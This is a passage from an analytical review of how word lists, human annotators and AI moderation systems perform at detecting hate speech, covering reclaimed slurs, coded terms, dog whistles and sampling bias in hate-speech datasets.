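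| In-group | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Out-group | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

For texts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores fit the annotators' views much better if the author was not Black. Perspective never scored such a text below 0.40, while the annotators wanted only 24% of them reported if the author was Black. A platform that relied on Perspective would in effect have moderated a Black user's texts containing the word as if the user were not Black.

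The gap of 0.14 shows that Perspective's scores for n-word texts with an out-group author were at about the right level, but not that it could tell these texts apart. Annotators agreed slightly less than chance about which of the texts to report, so the share who would report a text was usually near the average of 54%. By a rough calculation, a scorer that gave all 100 texts a score of 0.54 would also have been off by about 0.14. A word list does worse. If a match counts as a score of 1, its average gap for the n-word is 0.76 with an in-group author and 0.46 with an out-group author.

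Only some of Perspective's errors came from reacting to the slur. It gave a high score to a remark about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, but only about 0.10 to a tweet that told someone to shut up and called them the f-word. All the annotators would have reported that tweet if it had come from an outsider.

The study is small, and its texts are not typical posts. Chance and colleagues selected texts that Detoxify had rated either highly toxic or not toxic, which leaves out the middle of its range. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) lists 141 of the 300 texts as coming from Dynahate, a dataset written largely to fool a hate-speech classifier. The annotators all came through AI research networks, and the researchers don't claim that these annotators represent their communities. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of annotators. One passage gives six for the n-word, six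 for the f-word and nine for the b-word, but another swaps the numbers for the f-word and b-word. The answer totals fit nine for the b-word.

### The word list's score

All 300 texts contain one of the three slurs, so a word list that includes those slurs labels every text derogatory. To give each text a single correct label, Chance and Chang merged pride and insular reclamation, treated "neither" as derogatory, and took the majority vote. Under these labels, about 59% of the texts are reclaimed, so the list is right on about 41%. Its kappa is 0 because it gives every text the same label. Its recall is 100%, but only because the collection contains no hateful texts without a slur.

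The 41% depends heavily on which question supplies the correct answer. Pooling the individual answers that Chance and colleagues published, instead of taking majority votes, gives the share of answers that agree with the list:

| Answer that agrees with the list | F-word | B-word | N-word | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reclaimed, if the author is in-group | 51% | 64% | 27% | 49% |
| Derogatory, no assumption about the author | 57% | 68% | 46% | 58% |
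| Report, if the author is in-group | 29% | 41% | 24% | 32% |
| Report, if the author is out-group | 56% | 56% | 54% | 56% |

The same use of a slur can be both reclaimed and derogatory. For the n-word, annotators answered "reclaimed" 439 times out of 600 and "derogatory" 276 times. These add up to 715, so in at least 115 cases the same person gave both answers about the same text. Members of a group can use a reclaimed word to insult one another, and a label that allows only one of the two answers can't record that.

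The 59% share of reclaimed uses is not typical either. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) used HurtLex terms to find social media posts, then favoured those with words such as "pride" and "rainbow" to get more reclaimed uses. Five native speakers labelled each of the 4,983 posts. By majority vote, only 19% of the Italian posts were reclaimed, 15% of the Spanish and 9% of the English. Unlike Chance and colleagues' annotators, these annotators did not have to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group. Many of the posts that were not reclaimed used the terms neutrally. Agreement between annotators ranged from an alpha of 0.60 for Italian to 0.16 for English, the only language for which the dataset has no author profiles.

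### Eight newer systems on the same texts

With Perspective about to close, Chance and Chang tested possible replacements on the 300 texts. They chose four general-purpose language models and four systems built for moderation, and kept Perspective for comparison. The systems give different kinds of output, so the researchers had to decide which outputs would count as "derogatory".

| System | Output counted as "derogatory" |
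|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, WildLlama and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | The answer "derogatory" to a direct question |
| Google's ShieldGemma | A probability above 0.5 that the text breaks a hate-speech policy |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | The verdict "unsafe" |
| The Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard | The verdict that the text is a harmful request |
| Perspective | An identity-attack score above 0.7 |

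This mapping is convenient but imprecise. Llama Guard can label a post unsafe for reasons other than the slur, and WildGuard is designed to check people's requests to chatbots rather than their posts to each other.

No system agreed well with the majority vote. Kappa over all three slurs ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word and negative for almost every system on the n-word. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed text and nearly every derogatory one, so it behaved almost exactly like a word list. Its accuracy was 37%, slightly worse than the list's 41%. Labelling every text "reclaimed" would have got 59% right. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, after Chance and Chang added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt.

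Adding the definitions, which the researchers call steering, also raised Gemma 2's F1 score but lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. Unlike the short prompt, the longer one also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group. The human labels are based on the same assumption, so some of the improvement may have come from asking the models the question that the annotators had answered.

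Steering ShieldGemma meant adding a sentence to its hate-speech policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for reclaimed texts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, its estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of text, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed texts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word the two falls were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word the probability fell further for derogatory texts. ShieldGemma had mostly become more lenient, which raises the score on a collection where most texts are reclaimed. A system that labels every text as reclaimed has a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's after steering.

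The systems date from about 2024 and were well behind the leading models when the audit appeared in 2026. The results are relevant to platforms that still use these systems, but they are weak evidence about what current models can do.

### When the majority vote is not a ground truth

If members of a community disagree this much, their majority vote may be no better a ground truth than the word list. For the n-word, this objection is largely correct. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychometrics, estimates how closely the average answers of two panels would correlate if each had $k$ members:

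$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\,\alpha}.$$

Applying it to the alphas for "reclaimed or not" gives about 0.71 for the nine b-word annotators and 0.39 for the six f-word annotators. For the n-word, where alpha is slightly negative, it gives no positive correlation. A second panel of six would produce majority votes more or less unrelated to the first panel's, so even a perfect moderation system could not be expected to agree with such votes beyond chance.

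In their audit, Chance and Chang found the best agreement on the b-word and the worst on the n-word, and concluded that the systems serve Black users worst. But the labels are also most reliable for the b-word and least reliable for the n-word, so the same pattern could appear even if the systems handled all three words equally well. Results that don't depend on the majority vote, such as Perspective's minimum score of 0.40 for the n-word, are better evidence for their conclusion.

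The criticism of the word list also holds no matter which annotator is right. The list's kappa is 0 against each annotator because it gives every text the same label, and its accuracy averages 49% across them.

Chance and colleagues argue that the disagreement is information about how a community understands a word, and that researchers shouldn't treat it as error. Their method left room for disagreement, since they asked people to answer from their own experience and not as representatives of a community, and gave them no training. Dorn and colleagues' annotators, who had a detailed definition of harm, agreed far more. Some of the disagreement could still be ordinary inconsistency. Having the same people label the same texts again a few weeks later would show how much, since people with settled views should mostly give the same labels.

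Evaluators can respect disagreement among annotators by keeping all the votes. If three of six annotators would report a text, a score of 0.5 matches their votes exactly, while a word list's label of 0 or 1 is off by 0.5 either way. But a constant score can also come close to the votes when they vary little from text to text, as the n-word figures show, so evaluators should also check that a system gives higher scores to texts that more people would report.

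If a platform needs a yes-or-no decision, it has to choose how many objections are enough to report a text. This choice can matter more than the choice of system. For the n-word with an in-group author, the gap between Perspective and the annotators was 0.27 when one vote was enough and 0.74 when it took a majority.

Asking about in-group and out-group authors separately also helps, because it stops annotators from assuming different authors. It moved the share of "report" answers from 32% to 56%. But even with the author's membership fixed, agreement was low, with alpha no higher than 0.25, so much of the disagreement must have other causes.

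Platforms usually don't know who wrote a post, either. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to infer something about the author on Ferrando and colleagues' data. They had a language model guess from each tweet and its author's profile whether the author seemed to belong to or side with the LGBTQ+ community. They then trained a second model on these guesses and combined it with a classifier for reclaimed use. The combination got an F1 of 0.88 on Italian tweets and 0.64 on Spanish ones, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for an ordinary classifier, and the differences were small enough to be random. The ordinary classifier already had access to the profiles, so the result shows only that adding explicit guesses to them didn't help. Tedeschini and Fasulo warn that such profiling threatens privacy and invites stereotyping. Chance and colleagues oppose it outright because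 they say it supports surveillance.

### Using keywords to find over-penalised speech

Keywords can also help find a moderation system's mistakes. Twitter, which later published hate-speech figures based on a count of slurs, used keywords to audit its own software. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022) examined a model that scored English tweets for "marginal abuse", meaning unpleasant content that was within the rules. Twitter did not delete high-scoring tweets, but it stopped recommending them to people who didn't follow the author.

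The auditors compared the audited model's decisions with the majority vote of five human annotators per tweet, and trained a simple linear model to predict from a tweet's words whether it was a false positive. They read through the 350 words with the largest weights, out of a vocabulary of 6,313, and sorted many of them into groups. One group contained words with reclaimed uses, including the n-word, "bitch" and "slut". Others contained names for identities, such as "gay" and "Muslim", and words common in counter-speech, such as "racist". The auditors could therefore identify kinds of speech that the audited model over-penalised without starting from a word list or having any data on who wrote the tweets.

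This audit used keywords only to mark tweets for closer study. The same words would have done badly as labelling rules, since annotators found abuse in 49% of the tweets with "bitch", 27% of those with the n-word, 23% of those with "slut" and 22% of those with "queer". The shares would probably be lower in ordinary tweets, because Twitter deliberately oversampled tweets likely to be abusive. Of the 33 keywords, "racist" predicted abuse best, at 67%. Twitter's definition of marginal abuse included claims that someone is morally inferior, so calling a person racist could itself count.

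To reduce the false positives, Yee and colleagues added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing the keywords, most of them harmless, to the training data. They then measured, for each keyword, how often an abusive tweet without it scored higher than a harmless tweet with it. This rate improved for some keywords and worsened for others, and they couldn't find out why. The gap between the best and worst keywords narrowed from 0.317 to 0.264, but the model's average precision on a random sample of tweets fell from 0.657 to 0.645.

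The method finds false positives only where the annotators disagreed with the model, so if they also mistook a reclaimed slur for abuse, the tweet counted as a correct flag. Yee and colleagues considered this error a particular risk for reclaimed speech and for African American English. Labellers have also over-flagged that dialect in tweets selected with Hatebase.

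## Coded and changing words: what a fixed list misses

Coded terms express hate through words that look ordinary and that most speakers still use in their ordinary sense, unlike reclaimed slurs, which look hateful but are used harmlessly. "Gammon" is a type of ham, and in Britain it is now also an insult for a certain kind of angry conservative. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, point out that the word simultaneously gained a meaning, moved into political discussion and became more negative. Franzese and colleagues call this pattern *polysemy retention*, because the word keeps its old sense alongside the new one.

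Some coded terms are *dog whistles*, which mean one thing to the general public and another to a small group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) explains how they work using the word "cosmopolitan", which most people understand as "worldly" and some antisemites as "Jewish". The choice of word also hints at who the speaker is. Listeners in the group recognise the hint and work out the coded meaning, while everyone else takes the word literally. If anyone objects, the speaker can claim to have meant only the literal sense.

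A term can also lose its coded meaning. Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of murder, featured in a television advertisement for George Bush's 1988 presidential campaign, and critics soon called the advertisement racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that mentions of Horton in speeches to Congress came at first from extremely conservative speakers, but soon from more liberal ones. A word list that included Horton's name would have matched both the earlier and the later speeches.

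### Leave the word out or put it in

The platform in the earlier worked example has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are hateful, and the list matches 2,000. Suppose 500 of the unmatched posts contain "tourists". Of these, 50 use it as a coded name for an immigrant group, and the other 450 are about holidaymakers.

| | "Tourists" left out | "Tourists" added |
|---|---|---|
| Matched posts | 2,000 | 2,500 |
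| Hateful posts matched | 400 | 450 |
| False positives | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| False negatives | 600 | 550 |
| Precision | 20% | 18% |
| Recall | 40% | 45% |

Either choice puts wrong labels in the ground truth. If the compilers leave the word out, a moderation system that catches the 50 coded posts gets 50 extra false positives. If they add it, a system that correctly ignores the holidaymakers gets 450 extra false negatives. Adding the word raises the perfect system's precision, measured against the list, from 40% to 45% but lowers its recall from 20% to 18%.

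Whether a word is worth adding depends on $w$, the hateful share of the new posts it matches, here 50/500 = 0.1. Precision rises only if $w$ is above the list's current precision. For F1, let $T$ be the number of hateful posts matched, $M$ the number of posts matched and $H$ the number of hateful posts on the platform. A word that matches $n$ new posts raises F1 only if

$$\frac{2(T + wn)}{M + n + H} > \frac{2T}{M + H}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad w > \frac{T}{M+H} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

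The list's F1 is 0.27, so a new word improves it only if $w$, the share of the posts it adds that are hateful, is above 0.13. "Tourists" is below that threshold, so adding it makes the list slightly worse. The threshold is low because the list performs poorly; with an F1 of 0.8, more than 40% of the posts a new word adds would have to be hateful.

The value of $w$ also varies from place to place. On a travel forum, "tourists" might appear in 5,000 posts and be hateful in five, so $w$ would be 0.001. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most of the 340 terms in their dog-whistle glossary, such as "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve", also have harmless meanings, which may be more common than the coded ones.

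The race lexicon that Gunturi, Mun and colleagues (2026) built for *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* does include coded words. It has 1,136 slurs for Black, Hispanic and Asian people, 43 neutral names for these groups, and 77 dog whistles from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary, including "urban", "foreigner", "cartel" and "high iq". Gunturi and colleagues used the lexicon to find Reddit posts and had a language model label them. They first narrowed about 150,000 matching posts to those with a personal story among the replies, then to those with a sentence that resembled a known stereotype. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a racial stereotype in only 14.1% of the 25,549 remaining posts.

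If the lexicon had been used to label stereotypes, it would therefore have mislabelled 86% of these posts, even after two further filters. The coded words explain only some of these errors, since the lexicon also matches any post containing "Black" or "Asian". Perspective flagged 10.1% of the posts with stereotypes and 9.4% of the replies that told a personal story to challenge one, so it barely distinguished the two.

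### From 21,263 entries to 19 words

Franzese and colleagues searched existing lists for words that have both a harmless and a hateful sense and whose meaning has shifted over time. They built their lexicon, HALTT (A HAte Lexicon Through Time), by merging nine lists and applying a series of filters.

| Step | Entries left |
|---|---|
| Merge the nine lists | 21,263 |
| Keep singular words of at least four letters with a usable Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
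| Keep words with an offensive and a neutral sense, no more than 30 definitions, and neither too few nor too many occurrences in old and modern texts | 2,503 |
| Have a language model judge the definitions without seeing the word | 522 |
| Have two language models compare past and present usage | 23 |
| Read the definitions and sample passages by hand | 19 |

The old texts were about 50 million American newspaper articles from 1770 to 1964. The modern ones were about 50 million posts from 2001 to 2024, mostly from extremist forums. A word had to occur at least four times in each collection and at most 100,000 times in total.

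In the fourth step, the researchers hid each word from the model, Qwen3-4B, and showed it only the Wiktionary definitions, because language models learn mostly from recent text and tend to classify a word by its current reputation. The model's task was to determine whether at least one definition was offensive and at least one was not. Wiktionary's own tags already indicated that every remaining word met this condition, yet the model rejected 79% of them. When the prompt included two solved examples and some quotations, it rejected only 3%. Franzese and colleagues considered this version too lenient and used the stricter one. But if the tags are mostly right, the lenient version was more accurate, and the strict one removed many words that have both offensive and inoffensive senses.

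Franzese and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash two personas in separate prompts: a linguist from the early 20th century and a modern computational linguist who specialises in online safety. Each persona picked the words that were hateful in its own time, and a word that only one of them picked counted as changed. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their words, and runs of different models about 5%, so the researchers ran each model ten times and pooled its answers. This gave 48 words for Pro and 36 for Flash. They kept the 23 words that were in both pools, then removed "simp", "stan", "troll" and "yahoo" by hand.

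The final 19 words include "curry", "pansy", "scab", "snowflake", "tart" and "wench". The 19 words have 117 senses in total, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory. Franzese and colleagues had chosen five words in advance as a check ("karen", "ratchet", "shill", "snowflake" and "thuggish"), and all five survived. The prompt for the historical persona weakens this check, because it gave "snowflake" as an example of an inoffensive word. It also gave "retarded", which is in the final 19 too. The personas' historical classifications are also doubtful. "Swine" made the list as a word that has changed since the early 20th century, but Shakespeare already used it as an insult.

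The fall from 21,263 entries to 19 is weak evidence about the quality of the nine lists. More than 19 of their words are ambiguous. The count was 2,503 before the language-model step, and even that is too low, because the limit of 100,000 occurrences removed very common words, which cause the most false positives. Since every candidate came from an existing list, HALTT can't contain a coded term that all nine lists missed.

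HALTT also depends heavily on Wiktionary. *Explain the Flag* (2026), which drew on it for hate-speech terms, reports that Wiktionary's entries don't always keep up with recent changes in usage and often treat reclaimed uses as derogatory.

Fifteen of the 18 words that Franzese and colleagues counted are more common in the old newspapers than in the modern posts. "Swine" occurs 37,265 times in the newspapers and 237 times in the posts. The counts come from plain word matching, which doesn't separate a word's different senses. The modern figures also look too low, since the f-slur supposedly occurs only 186 times in some 50 million posts, most of them from extremist forums.

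Franzese and colleagues suggest using HALTT to test whether moderation systems flag curry recipes or reports of snow, but they haven't yet run such a test.

### Slang that travels

New coded terms often start in small communities. Benzoni (2026), in *Lexical laundering*, followed several of them from fringe forums to mainstream platforms for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, an organisation that studies extremism. The data covered more than 15 platforms, including 4chan, X, Reddit and YouTube, from September 2025 to March 2026. Researchers searched for about 1,000 keywords that the institute had developed over years of work on antisemitism. Only 30% to 50% of the matches were relevant, so a language model sorted them, with an F1 of 0.87 against hand-labelled samples, leaving about 305,000 antisemitic posts. Used alone as a labelling rule, even this specialist list would have mislabelled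 at least half of the posts it matched.

About a quarter of the antisemitic posts came from 4chan, but the researchers had kept only 20% of the posts they collected there. Benzoni estimates 4chan's true share at about 60%. For antisemitic abuse between users, 4chan's share was 51% of 47,119 posts, or 84% after correcting for the discarded posts. The 84% is probably too high, because it was calculated as if the researchers had discarded posts only from 4chan, and they also discarded posts from several other sources.

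Benzoni describes four stages with one example each:

- **Still on the fringe.** Antisemitic compounds ending in a homophobic slur stayed mostly on 4chan, which had nearly three quarters of all uses. Nobody could mistake them for harmless slang.
- **Waiting for an event.** "Gorillion", which mocks the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, was in steady use on forums for years. Its use on X rose sharply from October 2023, when the war in Gaza began.
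- **Mainstream, with two meanings.** "Goyslop" combines a Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew with "slop", and comes from a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites spread unhealthy food. It took off on several platforms in late 2025. One health influencer used it in 37 videos in six months.
- **An ordinary word part.** The ending "-maxxing" spread from misogynist forums into everyday talk about self-improvement, and extremists now use it to form antisemitic words.

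It can be hard to decide whether a post flagged for "goyslop" is a false positive. Many newer users apply the word to any processed food or mass-produced entertainment, with little idea of where it came from. Such a post expresses no hostility to Jews, but it still spreads a word built on a conspiracy theory. The problem with "-maxxing" is simpler, because a wildcard would match a lot of gym advice as well as the antisemitic words.

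The study gives stronger evidence that these words spread than of how fast they spread. Its charts for "gorillion" and "goyslop" go back years before September 2025, and it doesn't explain where the earlier counts came from. Platforms also differ greatly in how much of their data researchers can see. Benzoni argues that software that compares meanings will miss these terms, as blocklists do, but reports no test of this.

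### Can language models recognise coded terms?

Early results were poor. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 what each dog whistle in their glossary meant. It gave the coded meaning in 8.5% of its answers to a plain question, and in 54.3% when the prompt defined dog whistles and hinted at a secret meaning. It did much better on terms from formal politics than on internet slang. Perspective rated hateful sentences as less toxic when a dog whistle replaced the group's ordinary name.

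Newer models do much better on terms that people have already explained online. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired a harmful sense, such as "Android" for a person of low status. Others are sexual euphemisms or terms for crimes. They tested moderation services and language models on 490 harmful sentences.

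| System | Harmful sentences flagged |
|---|---|
| Perspective | 5.9% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to look up terms on the web | 92.9% |

Gemini's overall accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged only about four of the 134 harmless sentences in the test, so it didn't achieve this by flagging everything. The last row is also encouraging, because a small model that can look words up doesn't need retraining whenever the slang changes.

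But the collection included a term only if the first page of Google results showed its harmful meaning, and the harmful test sentences apparently all came from that collection. The test therefore doesn't cover terms too new or obscure for anyone to have explained them online.

Posts from real users seem harder. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 could tell if a post contained coded language of any kind, hateful or not. The models were right 79% to 82% of the time with a basic prompt and 83% to 84% with the best one. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) still call research on detecting coded antisemitism "nascent".

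Language models can define coded words much better when they see examples of them in use. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the similarly titled study of reclaimed slurs, tested models from 2024 on the vocabulary of two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. Llama 3.3 defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly without any context, and 90.3% after seeing ten posts that used the term. When the models had to identify which words belonged to a forum's in-group language, the best F1 was 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. These scores are not directly comparable, because 46% of the Incels test words were in-group terms, against 13% for Stormfront. Calling every word an in-group term would have scored 63% on Incels and 23% on Stormfront, so the best models beat that baseline by a wider margin on Stormfront.

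A change in the test data can also look like a change in a model's ability. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and most scored lower at detecting hate in the later posts. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that the models rely on older meanings of words. However, the hateful share of the sample also appears to have fallen from about 50% to about 30%, judging by the scores of a model that never correctly flagged a post. A smaller hateful share lowers F1 by itself, and even a program that called every post hateful would have dropped from 0.66 to 0.45.

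Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the models' ranking on these posts with their rankings on four fixed hate-speech tests. All four correlations were slightly negative, between −0.15 and −0.28, but with so few models the true values could be zero. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that the fixed tests predict which models handle changing language best.

### Why a list can't reveal its own misses

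In the worked example, the list matches the same 2,000 posts whether the other 98,000 include 0, 600 or 6,000 hateful posts. Evaluators therefore can't measure the list's recall by reading only the matches. They also need the laborious sampling of unmatched posts described earlier.

A list can pick out posts that are more hateful on average and still miss most of the hateful ones. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of 110 million messages from the social network Parler, counted a message as hateful if it contained a term from Weaponized Word, one of the lists merged for HALTT. As a check, GPT-4o rated messages for hatefulness, and those with a listed term averaged 2.39, compared with 1.48 for the others. These averages don't show how many hateful messages the list missed. In the worked example, matched posts are 33 times as likely to be hateful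 as unmatched ones, yet 60% of the hateful posts are unmatched.

A fixed list may miss a lot of hateful content where people mostly avoid open slurs. UC Irvine's *Multi-university study maps link between explicit and implicit antisemitic content* (2025) describes research on two banned Reddit communities popular with followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Only a small fraction of members posted openly antisemitic content, but more than a third of users posted implicitly antisemitic content.

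A second list can reveal some of the terms missing from the first, but not those missing from both. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 to name dog whistles, and it produced 153 of the 340 in their glossary, including 69% of those from formal politics but only 13% of the informal online ones. These figures measure recall against the glossary, since nobody has a complete list of dog whistles. The researchers acknowledge that they are outsiders to nearly all the groups they studied, whose members have little reason to explain their codes.

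Human labellers can miss a code too. In some French online communities, "Suédois" ("Swedes") is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. *ToxiFrench* (2025) describes a post saying that something costs no more than "teachers and Swedes", which GPT-4o-mini took for a remark about prices. A human labeller who didn't know the code would probably have made the same mistake. Even a large random sample will therefore underestimate how much hate a list misses, unless the labellers know the community's codes.

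De Kock and colleagues found such terms without starting from a list. A program searched the Incels and Stormfront forums for words whose use seemed typical of each group, and proposed 3,050 candidates per forum. Sociologists who specialise in these groups then read ten example posts per word and confirmed 1,401 terms for Incels and 399 for Stormfront. Many of these terms aren't hateful and only mark the speaker as a member, so they would make a poor labelling rule. The list would also go out of date quickly, because members keep combining word parts into new terms. Just seven word parts are the basis for 570 of the Incels terms.

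## Test sets collected with hate-word lists, compared with random samples

Researchers often use a word list to choose which posts people will label, even when they don't trust the list to label the posts itself. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, built one of the best-known datasets of this kind. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, downloaded the tweets of the 33,458 users they found, and drew about 25,000 tweets at random from those containing a Hatebase term. At least three crowd workers sorted each tweet into hate speech, offensive language that isn't hate speech, or neither. The researchers told the workers that a particular word, however offensive, does not necessarily make a tweet hateful.

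The published dataset has 24,783 labelled tweets. By majority vote, 1,430 of them (5.8%) are hate speech, 19,190 (77%) are offensive but not hate speech, and 4,163 (17%) are neither. The labellers unanimously chose hate speech for only 1.3% of the tweets. Since the tweets were chosen because they contained a term listed in Hatebase, 5.8% is an estimate of the list's precision as a labelling rule for hate speech. If offensive tweets also count as harmful, the precision is 83%, so how well the list performs depends almost entirely on the definition. The estimate reflects common terms more than rare ones, because most tweets in a random draw contain common terms. Some of the harmless tweets were included because Hatebase listed "charlie" and "bird".

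Labellers didn't always follow the instruction about single words. They marked one tweet as hate speech when it called curiosity a bitch, and another when it asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" team name Redskins. Davidson and colleagues suspected that they had skimmed these tweets and picked out the bad words. The classifier trained on the data had an overall F1 of 0.90, but most of that came from the large offensive class. On hate speech, its precision was 0.44 and recall was 0.61.

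### What selection hides

In the earlier worked example, the list matches 2,000 of 100,000 posts, and 400 of the matched posts are hateful. Suppose people label these 2,000 posts correctly and nobody reads the rest. Their labels give a much better test than the list's own labels, which ranked the worst system first. System C, which flags nearly every post with a listed word, now gets a precision of only 21%. But the test still leaves out the 600 hateful posts without a listed word and every false positive among the unmatched posts.

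The gap between the two kinds of test set matters most when a system has learned to handle posts with listed words well but not other posts. System B, which finds 70% of hateful posts whether or not they contain a listed word, can be compared with an improved version of system C, which no longer flags harmless posts that contain one.

| | B | Improved C |
|---|---|---|
| True precision | 70% | 100% |
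| True recall | 70% | 40% |
| Precision on the matched posts | 100% | 100% |
| Recall on the matched posts | 70% | 95% |

The improved C is clearly better than B on the selected posts, but it misses 600 hateful posts on the whole platform, compared with 300 for B. Labelling more matched posts would make the result more precise, but it would still be misleading.

Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, measured how much hate without keywords appears in three real datasets. They searched each dataset for 1,532 slurs from Hatebase and 298 swear words from another list. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows how well the presence of a keyword agrees with the human labels if abusive and offensive tweets both count as harmful.

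| Dataset | How its makers chose the tweets | Hateful or abusive tweets without a keyword | Kappa between keywords and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hatebase terms | 22 of 1,430 (2%) | 0.06 |
| Founta | A random sample, plus tweets with listed terms and negative sentiment | 2,292 of 4,965 (46%) | 0.74 |
| AbuseEval | Mostly milder searches, such as "you are" and "gun control" | 2,163 of 2,927 (74%) | 0.30 |

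Recognising hate without slurs or swearing barely affects a model's score on the Davidson tweets, because the set has only 22 such examples. The Founta set has plenty, but its human labels agree so well with the keywords that a word list alone would score respectably. Yin and Zubiaga attribute this agreement partly to brief instructions, which left crowd workers to rely on the words. Another reason is that "offensive" largely means swearing, which a list of swear words finds. In the Davidson set, the kappa between keywords and labels is low mainly because 99% of the tweets contain a keyword, so keywords can't separate the classes.

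Yin and Zubiaga then trained the language model BERT on each dataset. It often mistook abuse without keywords for normal speech, more often than it flagged normal speech with keywords as abuse. Its macro F1 was 0.63 to 0.75 when tested on the dataset it had learned from and 0.47 to 0.63 on the other two. Yin and Zubiaga advise against using slurs to draw the initial sample. They recommend that researchers who need search terms apply them after taking a random sample, and prefer inoffensive ones. They make an exception for communities that often use reclaimed slurs, where a slur search can supply the harmless examples a model needs, as long as the data also has enough abuse without keywords.

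### Models that learn the search terms

Inoffensive search terms also distort datasets. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined a set of 16,165 tweets collected with 17 search terms, which was then the most frequently used dataset in the field. Many of its sexist tweets were about women commentating on sport, so the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer".

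Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these tweets and ran it on 500 new ones that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. They also retrained and tested the classifier on the original data with some words deleted. Its F1 fell from 80.5 to 76.3 without the 17 search terms, and to 74.7 without 25 topic words unrelated to abuse. On five other datasets, the classifier's F1 was between 53 and 62.

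Apart from the problem with the search terms, two users had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single user had written 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising these users' styles. The six datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compared also came from different sources, including Wikipedia, Twitter and Facebook, which makes it hard to separate the effect of how the texts were selected from the effect of where they came from.

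Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the effect of the sampling method from that of the source by sampling each source in different ways. On Wikipedia discussion pages, a classifier's F1 for abusive posts was 65.6 in random subsets and 52.0 in subsets collected with topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". On comments from news sites, F1 was 33.7 in random subsets and 28.9 in topic-word subsets. The source therefore affected F1 more than the sampling method did.

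Topic words made these tests harder, probably because they removed many of the harmless posts that look nothing like abuse. Keyword selection can lower scores this way, but it can also raise them by removing hateful posts that lack the usual words or by increasing the share of hateful posts. Evaluators can't tell which effect is larger without also testing on a random sample.

### Racial bias

Selecting tweets by word list can also over-represent some groups of speakers. Hatebase has well over a thousand terms, but a few that are common in African American English occur on Twitter far more often than most of the others. A search for the whole list therefore returns many tweets in that dialect. Many use the n-word or "bitch" casually, and labellers tended to call such tweets offensive or hateful.

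Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, then ran all five on tweets by users whose language resembled that of mostly Black or mostly white neighbourhoods. The classifier trained on the Hatebase tweets labelled 4.9% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 17.3% as offensive, compared with 1.9% and 6.5% of the white-aligned ones. The classifier trained on the Founta data labelled 11.1% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 6.1% of the white-aligned ones.

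One word explains a good part of the gap in hate speech predictions between Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets. The form of the n-word ending in "-a" appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets containing it, the classifier trained on the Hatebase tweets called 58% of the Black-aligned ones and 65% of the white-aligned ones hate speech, though it called more of the Black-aligned ones offensive. Multiplying the two rates for each group shows that the word accounts for about 1.2 of the 3 percentage points between the groups.

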